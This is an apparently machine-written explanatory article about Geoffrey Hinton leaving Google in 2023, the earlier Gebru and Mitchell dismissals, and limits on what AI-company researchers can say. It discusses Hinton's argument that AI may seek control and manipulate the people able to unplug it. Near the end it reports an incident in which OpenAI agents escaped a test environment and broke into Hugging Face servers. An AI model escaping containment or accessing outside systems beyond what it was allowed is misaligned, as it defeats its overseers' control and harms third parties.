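# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 departure from Google to speak freely about AI risk

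## Hinton's resignation from Google and the reasons he gave

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left Google after ten years so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words might affect the company. Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, is a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models. Hinton had no quarrel with Google and said repeatedly in interviews that month that it had acted responsibly.

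Hinton warned of both misuse and existential risk. Misuse risk is the harm that people do when they deliberately use AI for bad ends, such as disinformation or weapons. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of the first day's coverage leaned towards misuse. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), for example, opened with Hinton's fear of "bad actors" and of a public unable to tell real material from fake. But in a PBS interview of 9 May, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), Hinton said that he was mainly talking about superintelligent machines taking control from people, and called fake news and lost jobs severe but separate problems.

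### A decade at Google

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns from examples by changing those strengths, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972 and continued through decades when most of the field thought the idea hopeless. In the 1980s he and his colleagues showed what a network could learn through backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the network's output to calculate how each connection should change to reduce that error.

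According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Hinton and two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that recognised images far better than earlier programs did. Google bought their company, DNNresearch, for $44 million in 2013, and Hinton joined Google that March. According to Silicon UK's *Godfather Of AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Quits Google*, he planned from the start to split his time between the company and his university research, and he worked at Google part-time until he left as a vice president and engineering fellow. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

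### What changed his mind

For about fifty years, Hinton built neural networks mainly to learn how the brain works. He assumed that the brain learned better than software and that software would improve as it became more like the brain. He told PBS that several observations had changed his mind.

One reason was that, a year or two before he resigned, a large Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke is funny. Hinton had long used this ability as his private test of whether a program understood anything. Another was his estimate that the best language models held perhaps a thousand times as much general knowledge as any one person, with only about a trillion connections compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. He inferred that backpropagation might be a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses.

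In early 2023, Hinton arrived at the last part of his reasoning, which was that identical copies of a model can share what they learn. Engineers can run the same model on 10,000 machines. Each copy trains on different data and computes how its connections should change. All the copies then adopt the average of those changes, so each one benefits from the data the others processed. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which Hinton estimated convey hundreds of bits a second, compared with trillions for the machines.

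GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, added to Hinton's shock. Two days after announcing his resignation, he spoke by video at *MIT Technology Review*'s EmTech Digital conference. Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a machine transcript of the talk, includes the puzzle that impressed him. Some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

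The jokes and the paint puzzle are anecdotes, and a single success cannot show how reliably a model reasons. The arithmetic about connections shows that models store knowledge densely, but not that they learn more from each example, since a model reads far more text than a person could in a lifetime. The copying argument is stronger because it depends on a property of digital hardware, not on how clever a particular model is.

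Learning fast does not by itself make a machine dangerous, and at EmTech the magazine's Will Douglas Heaven asked Hinton where a machine would get motives of its own. Hinton called this a very good point, since evolution gave people goals they cannot switch off and machines did not evolve. But he said people will let AI systems set their own sub-goals, because that makes the systems more efficient, and that getting more control is a useful sub-goal for almost any purpose. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview for *The Spectator*, he added a Darwinian argument that if several AI systems compete, the one best at copying itself will win, and being kind to humans may not help it.

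The argument provides a motive but does not show that people would fail to notice or restrain it, and Hinton openly acknowledged at the time how little anyone knew. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere whom Hinton had mentored, disagreed with him, saying in CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In* (2023) that he did not think the technology of the day led naturally to human-level AI.

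Hinton's forecasts changed with his view of the brain. In a 2021 speech to graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN found after he resigned, he described autonomous weapons as a far more immediate terror than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". In March 2023 he told CBS News that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. By 5 May he was telling Alex Hern of the *Guardian* that it might take five to 20 years. *‘We’ve discovered the secret of immortality’* (Hern, 2023) also reports that Hinton would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred, and thought that language models might stall once they had consumed all the text on the web.

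Hinton's account of his earlier estimate varied slightly. He told the *Guardian* and *The New York Times* that it had been 30 to 50 years, but he had told CBS 20 to 50. He was not always talking about the same milestone, since "general-purpose AI" and "smarter than people" are different thresholds, so the numbers are best read as a record of his growing alarm, as are his odds of catastrophe. When Lazarus pushed him for a figure, he offered 50 per cent, loosely borrowing from Pascal the principle that a person who understands very little about two alternatives should treat them as equally likely.

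### From the CBS interview to the EmTech talk

Hinton began to say much of this while he still worked at Google. According to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), the CBS interview took place on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute in Toronto. CBS published its report on 25 March. In the interview, he gave his shorter forecast and expressed worry that computers might soon improve themselves. Prakash quotes him as saying that same month that he did not want "big for-profit companies to decide what is true", though he was then a vice president at one. When asked how likely AI was to try to wipe out humanity, he said, "It's not inconceivable, that's all I'll say."

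Reports differ on when Hinton gave notice. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE, both summarising the *Times* article of 1 May, say he told Google "last month", which points to April. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* also drew on the *Times* but says March. April is more likely, because newspapers normally count months from the date of publication. March would be right only if the *Times* had repeated the phrase unchanged from its conversation with Hinton in late April.

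On Thursday 27 April, Hinton spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and afterwards declined to disclose the details. CNN reported that he left Google that week. The *Times* broke the news on Monday 1 May, ten minutes before Lazarus arrived to interview him in north London, and Hinton posted a correction on Twitter the same day. He gave the EmTech talk on 3 May.

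### Two disagreements with the *Times*

In the article that Hinton corrected, Cade Metz wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton took this to imply that he had left to criticise Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces his reply that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts ...", and that Google had acted very responsibly.

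The two statements are strictly compatible, since Metz described a limit that Hinton observed while he was an employee, and Hinton described his purpose in leaving. But Hinton had cause to object, because readers would naturally infer from Metz's sentence that he would now criticize Google, and very little criticism followed. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes a later remark, apparently Hinton's, that sounds almost apologetic: "I was just correcting a nuance."

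Hinton also disputed the *Times*'s account of his regret. The paper reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, and quoted him as consoling himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it anyway. On the day the article appeared, he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", and then gave the same consolation. At EmTech, he said that Metz had tried very hard to get him to say he had regrets, and that he had finally conceded "maybe slight regrets", which the paper printed as regrets.

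That is Hinton's account of a private conversation, but his other statements are reasonably consistent. He did not think he had made a bad decision. He said that research on neural networks was reasonable in the 1970s and 1980s, when nobody could foresee where it would lead, and that until very recently the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote. He also told Lazarus that the choice might turn out to have been unfortunate. A person can regret a result without blaming himself for the choice that led to it, and headlines about a man who "regrets his life's work" ignored this distinction. In October 2023, he again said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.

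### Age, credibility and self-censorship

Hinton called his reasons for leaving "complicated" and gave Lazarus three. He was 75 and found technical work harder because it requires remembering fine details. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and people would be more likely to believe him if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to stop censoring himself, which he argued anyone who works for an organisation does to some degree, even without being told to.

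He gave the *Guardian* the same three reasons. BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reports his age ("it's time to retire") and his point that his praise of Google would be more credible if he didn't work there. At EmTech he gave a different list, starting with his age and his failing memory for code, then his new view of digital intelligence. Near the end he said a professor he thought highly of had told him that people were blind to the danger and would listen to him. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, a report of the talk for MIT's business school, also gives Hinton's age and change of mind as the reasons.

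Accounts differ on how much retirement mattered. Hinton put his age first when he listed his reasons to *The Spectator*, the *Guardian* and the EmTech audience. His correction on Twitter didn't mention it, and neither did a later profile in *Time*, which attributed his departure to alarm and a wish to speak freely. His own accounts all come from a single week, and their emphasis varies with the occasion more than the date. A short public statement about AI risk has little room for the trouble he was having with programming as he aged.

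In the *Guardian* interview, Hern writes that Hinton could have retired from "real work" and kept a well-paid ceremonial position at Google, but felt that he had to cut the tie completely. So he stopped doing research for Google because of his age, and also gave up the salary to avoid censoring himself. His account of what alarmed him changed least. In a more recent podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he still cited the Google chatbots that could explain a joke.

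When Hari Sreenivasan of PBS asked Hinton what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, Hinton answered, "Not much, really." The CBS interview supports this, since he had raised the possibility of human extinction on American television while he still worked at Google. His wording did become stronger, however. In March he would go no further than "not inconceivable", and in May he told *The Spectator* that there was "a significant chance". Resigning may have let him speak more freely, but his opinion was also changing quickly in those weeks, and the quotations alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

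Hinton told PBS that an employee who talks to reporters ought to consider the company's interests because the company is paying, and that it would not be quite honest to take the pay and ignore those interests. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which someone's pay, shares or loyalty could bias what they say on a matter of public concern. Hinton is unusual in having treated it as a reason to give up the pay. He did not complain of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids a present or former employee to criticise the company. He also did not say that he feared retaliation, which whistleblower protection laws address by shielding people who report wrongdoing or danger from reprisals by their employer. A better contract or law would not have removed his feeling that he owed Google some consideration.

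Hinton kept a financial tie to the AI industry after leaving Google. At EmTech, a reporter from the *Globe and Mail* asked whether he would keep his investment in Cohere, which builds large language models. Hinton said he would, partly because people there were his friends and partly because he expected such models to be very helpful. He answered openly, and his warnings about language models went against his own financial interest. Still, he had a stake in one of Google's smaller competitors while describing himself as free to say what he believed.

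### His defence of Google

Hinton praised Google for its restraint over about five years. Google developed the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and had its own chatbots long before the public saw one. At EmTech, Hinton said that Google held this technology back from about 2017 because it knew there could be bad consequences and did not want to damage its reputation. He called this period a holiday. It ended when OpenAI used transformers and Microsoft's money to build similar systems, and Microsoft released them to the public. Google then had to follow, and it released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

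He blamed competition for this and hardly blamed Google. He told Lazarus that a company can be cautious while it leads but loses that freedom once a rival releases a product. He told Hern that under capitalism, if a competitor does something, a company has no choice but to do the same. The Decoder (2023) reports him saying that Google had been as responsible as a company can be under capitalism, but ultimately answered to its shareholders.

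Hinton's defence of Google is narrower than it sounds. Google held back products, but by Hinton's own account OpenAI built its systems on the transformer, which Google invented, so Google's caution over chatbots did not contain the technology behind them. As he acknowledged, Google's wish to protect its reputation was also a commercial motive, and it happened to coincide with public safety for a few years. "No choice" also overstates the pressure, since Google could have waited, even though it would have lost a lot of ground to Microsoft. If Hinton is right about the pressure, his praise is not very reassuring, because it implies that even a careful company will stop being careful when a competitor overtakes it.

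Hinton's assessment of Google was also mostly limited to its handling of chatbots. It did not cover how the company had treated employees who raised other concerns about AI, including Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its ethical AI team, whom it fired in 2020.

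## Reactions to the resignation and the earlier dispute over Google's ethics researchers

After Hinton resigned, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him in a statement printed by VentureBeat, credited him with "foundational breakthroughs" and wished him well. Dean did not directly address Hinton's warnings, but said Google had been among the first companies to publish AI principles and remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI". Dean had also defended Google's treatment of Gebru in 2020, and within days of the resignation, former Google researchers were asking why Hinton had kept silent about it.

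### Agreement and disagreement about the danger

Some people who already worried about existential risk, including Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, took the resignation as evidence for their view. Hinton's change of mind deserved some weight, because he understood neural networks as well as anybody and was warning about technology he had spent his career developing. But the resignation was limited evidence, because he revealed no secrets about Google's systems and outsiders could judge his arguments just as well while he still worked there.

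Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton (Fortune, 2023), but he thought Hinton was rather pessimistic, and his own main concern was misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Gary Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton were not known for getting along, but that he had sent Hinton a word of appreciation. They still disagreed on the technical details but agreed that the risk was serious.

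Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him as completely disagreeing that machines will dominate humans "simply because they are smarter". Some weeks later, according to TechSpot, he called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun disputed the step from intelligence to domination, which Hinton supported with his argument about sub-goals, so they disagreed about how easily a capable system would come to seek control.

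Aidan Gomez, who had helped to invent the transformer as a 20-year-old intern at Google, told the Associated Press that the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. He was by then chief executive of Cohere, in which Hinton had invested. Gomez and LeCun both had the kind of conflict of interest that Hinton had left Google to escape, but that does not make them wrong. A stronger objection to Gomez's argument is that he was describing the models of 2023, while Hinton was forecasting their successors. Gomez also complained that talk of extinction harmed practical policy, and some of Google's former ethics researchers agreed.

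### The criticism that Hinton spoke late

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Gebru until Google dismissed them both. When Hinton resigned, she said this was the moment for him to call Gebru's firing wrong. She told the Associated Press she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google. In her view, it was a privilege to pass over the discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography already hurting people and "worry about something farther off".

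Safiya Noble, whose 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* examined racism in search results, contrasted Hinton with critics who had warned earlier and had not been paid $44 million. Google paid that sum for a company in which Hinton had two partners, so he did not receive all of it, but he could afford to give up a salary. Daily Dot reported that many people in technology were also comparing him with employees, especially women, who had blown the whistle while still in their jobs and lost them soon afterwards.

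Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, was harsher. At Google she had organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She says she was forced out in 2019, while Google says she left by choice. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had not seen him at any rally or heard him object when Google hired a union-busting firm. She argued that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe, and that anyone who stays quiet while colleagues lose their jobs is therefore "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns".

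In *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, Jennifer Korn reports that Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper on 2 May he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" about machines getting control over people. When Tapper raised Gebru's concerns, Hinton answered that they "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker replied that leaving might make speaking out easier but not more effective, because employees who stay can refuse together to do the work. She was stunned that anyone would deny that the present harms were existential for the people who suffer them.

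Hinton used the word to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives of particular people. In Hinton's sense, his ranking is hard to dispute unless the chance of a takeover is negligible, which is roughly what Whittaker believed. She saw no evidence that the models had a "spark of consciousness" and pointed out that people could unplug the servers. Her first point doesn't address his argument, since he had told PBS that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". Her second is a real objection, and he answered that a cleverer machine would manipulate the people who could unplug it.

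Hinton could have thought Gebru's subject less important than his own and still objected to how Google treated her, so his view of her subject doesn't settle whether he should have supported her.

Hinton replied to the criticism that August, in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He stood by his ranking, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". He said he had not interacted with Gebru at Google, and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted held conflicting views of it. That is a decent reason for not taking sides in a personnel dispute he had watched from a distance, but a weaker one for saying nothing about how Google reviewed research, which he could have discussed without deciding who had behaved well. He still offered no judgement in August, when he no longer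 had an employer's interests to consider.

### The paper and Google's demand

Tom Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) gives the fullest account of the earlier case. In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, decided to write a paper about large language models. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru added Mitchell and three other members of the Google team. They titled the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, after the idea that such a model strings words together by probability without understanding what they mean.

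"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviewed earlier findings on the energy that training consumes and on bodies of text too large for anyone to check, and included no new experiments. BERT, the model Google used in its search engine, was trained on 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3 on almost half a trillion. Much of that text came from websites whose users were mostly men, and the models reproduced its prejudices. Researchers found that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, completed "the man worked as" with a car salesman and "the woman worked as" with a prostitute, according to Rolling Stone India.

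"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned about disinformation, as Hinton would in 2023. But its position on the central question, whether language models understand language, was the opposite of his. Hinton became alarmed because he had decided that they do, whereas the parrot in the title stands for the view that they do not. He could hardly have endorsed the whole paper, though he could have defended the researchers' right to publish it.

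Dean knew about the paper in October and told Gebru that he would "definitely learn from reading it". By Simonite's account, it passed Google's internal review, and Gebru and her co-authors submitted it to a conference. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, gave Gebru about a week to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother), and told him to read it to her but not send it. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page response without knowing who her critics were.

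### Resigned or fired

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after she had time to settle her team. In the second, to a mailing list for women in Google's main AI laboratory, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quotes her advice to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", a reference to the company's diversity work.

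Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions. She said Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. Gebru says that Google fired her, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday and lost access to her company email before she returned.

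Both descriptions are partly accurate, but Gebru's departure was much closer to a dismissal than to an accepted resignation. She did threaten to leave, proposing a later date and a condition. Google refused the condition, chose its own date and cited her conduct. The common summary, that Google fired her for refusing to withdraw a paper, is therefore a little too simple. On the night it happened, Gebru herself tweeted that Google had fired her for the email to her colleagues.

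Dean made Google's case against the paper in an email to staff, quoted in Fortune (2020). He said that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research" on ways to reduce the problems it described. He also said that the authors had not allowed the two weeks Google required for internal review. The complaint about missing research seems to have been mainly about newer work on energy use, which one of the paper's eight sections did not cite. Authors ordinarily fix such a gap by revising, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. On timing, Alex Hanna, a sociologist on Gebru's team, later pointed to a finding that nearly half of the papers in Google's system were approved within a day of the deadline.

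Google told Simonite that another reason for its secrecy was that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. One Google researcher told him that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". In an NPR interview that KETR (2020) published, Gebru said her best guess was that the company "had been looking for a reason to terminate me" because she spoke up and because of the papers she wanted to write. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. There is good evidence that Google applied its review rules unusually strictly to this paper, but weaker evidence on whether the cause was its subject, its author or the quarrel over diversity.

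### Mitchell's dismissal and the later departures

About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter condemning Gebru's removal. Mitchell, who believed discrimination had played a part, wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept on alleged incidents. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, citing "multiple violations" of its conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since she may have broken a rule while gathering evidence for a complaint. It is not known whether Google would have fired another senior researcher for the same breach.

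Samy Bengio resigned that April after 14 years at Google. Many people saw this as a protest, but *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that his farewell email mentioned neither woman nor the dispute. Google had also moved the Ethical AI team out of his control in February, giving him a second reason to leave.

The February 2022 resignation letters of Hanna and the engineer Dylan Baker are more about Google than its models. The Tech Workers Coalition reprinted them together as *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*. Hanna and Baker (2022) describe managers who shouted when staff pointed out harm from Google's products, and leaders who had no reason to let employees influence the company's direction. Hanna and Baker both joined the research institute that Gebru had founded after her dismissal.

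Dean apologised in 2021 that Google had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity", but he did not apologise for the decision. Google put diversity goals into executives' performance reviews and said hundreds of its people still worked on responsible AI. It also required more input from lawyers and product teams on research into sensitive or commercial subjects. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models. He said the changes played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's technology.

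### The two cases compared

Gebru and Hinton were criticising different things. Gebru's paper dealt with a technology already used in Google's search engine, and she attacked the company's conduct in her emails. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Hinton talked about AI in general and about machines that did not yet exist, while praising Google. He gave his CBS interview while he still worked there, and even then no penalty was reported.

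But Hinton was also a Turing Award winner with ten years at the company, while Gebru had been there for two and led a team of about a dozen with Mitchell. Whittaker thought that sex and race also mattered, and that people had ignored women with more specific concerns until they heard it "from the father". The two cases differed in subject and in the speaker's rank and identity, so comparing them cannot show which of these protected Hinton. His comfortable experience is still a poor guide to what a more junior critic of Google's products could expect.

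Hinton also ended his own employment and gave up a salary, whereas Google chose the day Gebru and Mitchell left. Gebru told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2022), that she knew large technology companies would blacklist her. Simonite reports that she did have offers, but could not imagine working in the industry again soon. She went on to win wide recognition, including a Right Livelihood Award in September 2026. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Dean admitted that the company had taken a "reputational hit".

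### How far "responsibly" reaches

Hinton's statement that Google had "acted very responsibly" is consistent with this history only if it refers to releasing products, since a company can be careful with a chatbot and still treat an employee badly. He seems to have meant it that way. Prakash reports him calling Google a "proper steward" of how AI is deployed, and his examples were all about chatbots. As a verdict on Google's conduct as a whole, the statement went beyond what he had looked into, since by his own account he had formed no public view of the best-known case against the company.

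Even on products, Google deserves only part of the praise for its restraint. It announced in October 2019 that BERT was improving its search results, and in 2021 it gave language models a larger role in search, months after removing the two leaders of the team that studied the models' faults. In at least one case, Google's restraint came partly from the people it later dismissed. Their team had earlier helped persuade the company to offer only a very restricted face-recognition service, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs more freely.

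Hinton's plan for AI safety is difficult to separate from the earlier dispute. He told PBS that the people best placed to control a superintelligent system were the researchers building it, who could run many small experiments before it got out of hand. Those researchers would mostly work for companies like Google, and the plan depends on their being able to report results their employer does not want to hear, as Gebru and her co-authors had tried to do.

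## How employment at an AI company limits what researchers say

A job at an AI company can limit a researcher's speech in five ways. A contract can forbid criticism and make money depend on compliance. Confidentiality rules and review before publication can keep findings inside the company. A researcher may stay quiet for fear of dismissal. Loyalty or a financial interest can lead researchers to censor themselves without any rule or threat. Even an employee who speaks freely may not get a fair hearing, because people tend to read an employee's words as the company's.

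Hinton's account is evidence of only two limits on what researchers say. He censored himself out of consideration for the company that paid him, and he expected a fairer hearing after he left, when his praise of Google would be more credible. The evidence that contracts, review and dismissal also limit researchers comes from Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell and, in more detail, from OpenAI.

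### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company in May 2024. So did Jan Leike, who had worked closely with him on controlling superintelligent systems. Leike complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Few former employees had been so blunt, probably because OpenAI's exit agreements barred them from criticizing the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that same week that departing employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity.

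Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Piper thought these were likely to be worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement to stay silent in order to keep what they already had, whereas companies often pay extra for such silence. The first section of the agreement listed a former employee's equity. The employee had no right to any other equity, and kept the listed equity only while the agreement remained in effect. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he signed only to avoid losing his equity.

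Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the clause "should never have been something we had". He also said he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then published documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, though they were important.

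Within days OpenAI gave way and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released people from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, so the exception may have left some individually negotiated deals in place.

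Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and *The New York Times* put it at roughly $1.7 million. He kept the equity because OpenAI later changed its policy, but he could not have known that it would when he refused.

Hinton risked much less. He was 75, had sold his company years earlier, and gave up only future pay. He has never suggested that Google threatened anything he had already earned. A mid-career researcher with most of the family's savings in company shares would have needed much more courage to do the same.

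### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They asked companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have earned;
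- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former staff raise these concerns in public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Its request for open criticism would have covered Hinton's own warnings, since he revealed no trade secrets. But he had never faced the problem the letter addressed, so his endorsement was mostly in support of people who had.

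Companies would find the request about confidential information hardest to accept. An employee would decide alone that the other channels had failed, and the material might help a competitor or a hacker. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

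All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed his, but said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his employer. Four people are too few to compare the two companies, but their anonymity suggests that some OpenAI staff still feared a penalty after the company had dropped its threat to their equity.

### Review before publication

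While exit agreements limit researchers who leave, those who stay more often face the rule that the company must approve their papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former and current staff told the newspaper that the company had stopped a paper in which Google's Gemini model compared poorly with OpenAI's GPT-4. One said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile, but a person close to the company denied that it suppresses security research.

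These rules seem to have been mainly commercial. After OpenAI succeeded with the transformer, Google had an obvious reason to share less. A rule written to protect trade secrets can also restrict a paper about safety, because a finding that a model is unsafe is bad publicity for the product.

At OpenAI, the complaints were more directly about risk. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

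Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 for reasons similar to Hinton's. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he had helped draft the company's publication policies and thought some limits reasonable, but that they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and acknowledged that working at OpenAI affected how people heard what he said. Brundage described publication review, self-censorship and distrust of company employees together, which suggests that they are hard to separate in practice.

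The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In his farewell message, quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "an informal promotional entity" for the company. Cunningham was objecting to pressure on a whole research programme. Such pressure can affect which questions researchers study, long before they submit a paper for review.

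Most senior people who leave their posts don't do so to speak more freely. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google to found a startup, and Demis Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Neither Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* nor Tech Brew's *Google's AI godfathers are logging off* reports that either man wanted more freedom to speak. According to Tech Brew, Hassabis found little satisfaction as an executive and would rather be a scientist, and Google's researchers were frustrated that the company was selling scarce computing power to its competitors. Axios reports that several other employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April agreement letting the US military use Google's technology. They resigned to protest against the agreement, not because Google had silenced them.

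### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Balesni said that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

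The dispute grew out of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

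Each of the three described a different reason for the dismissal. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

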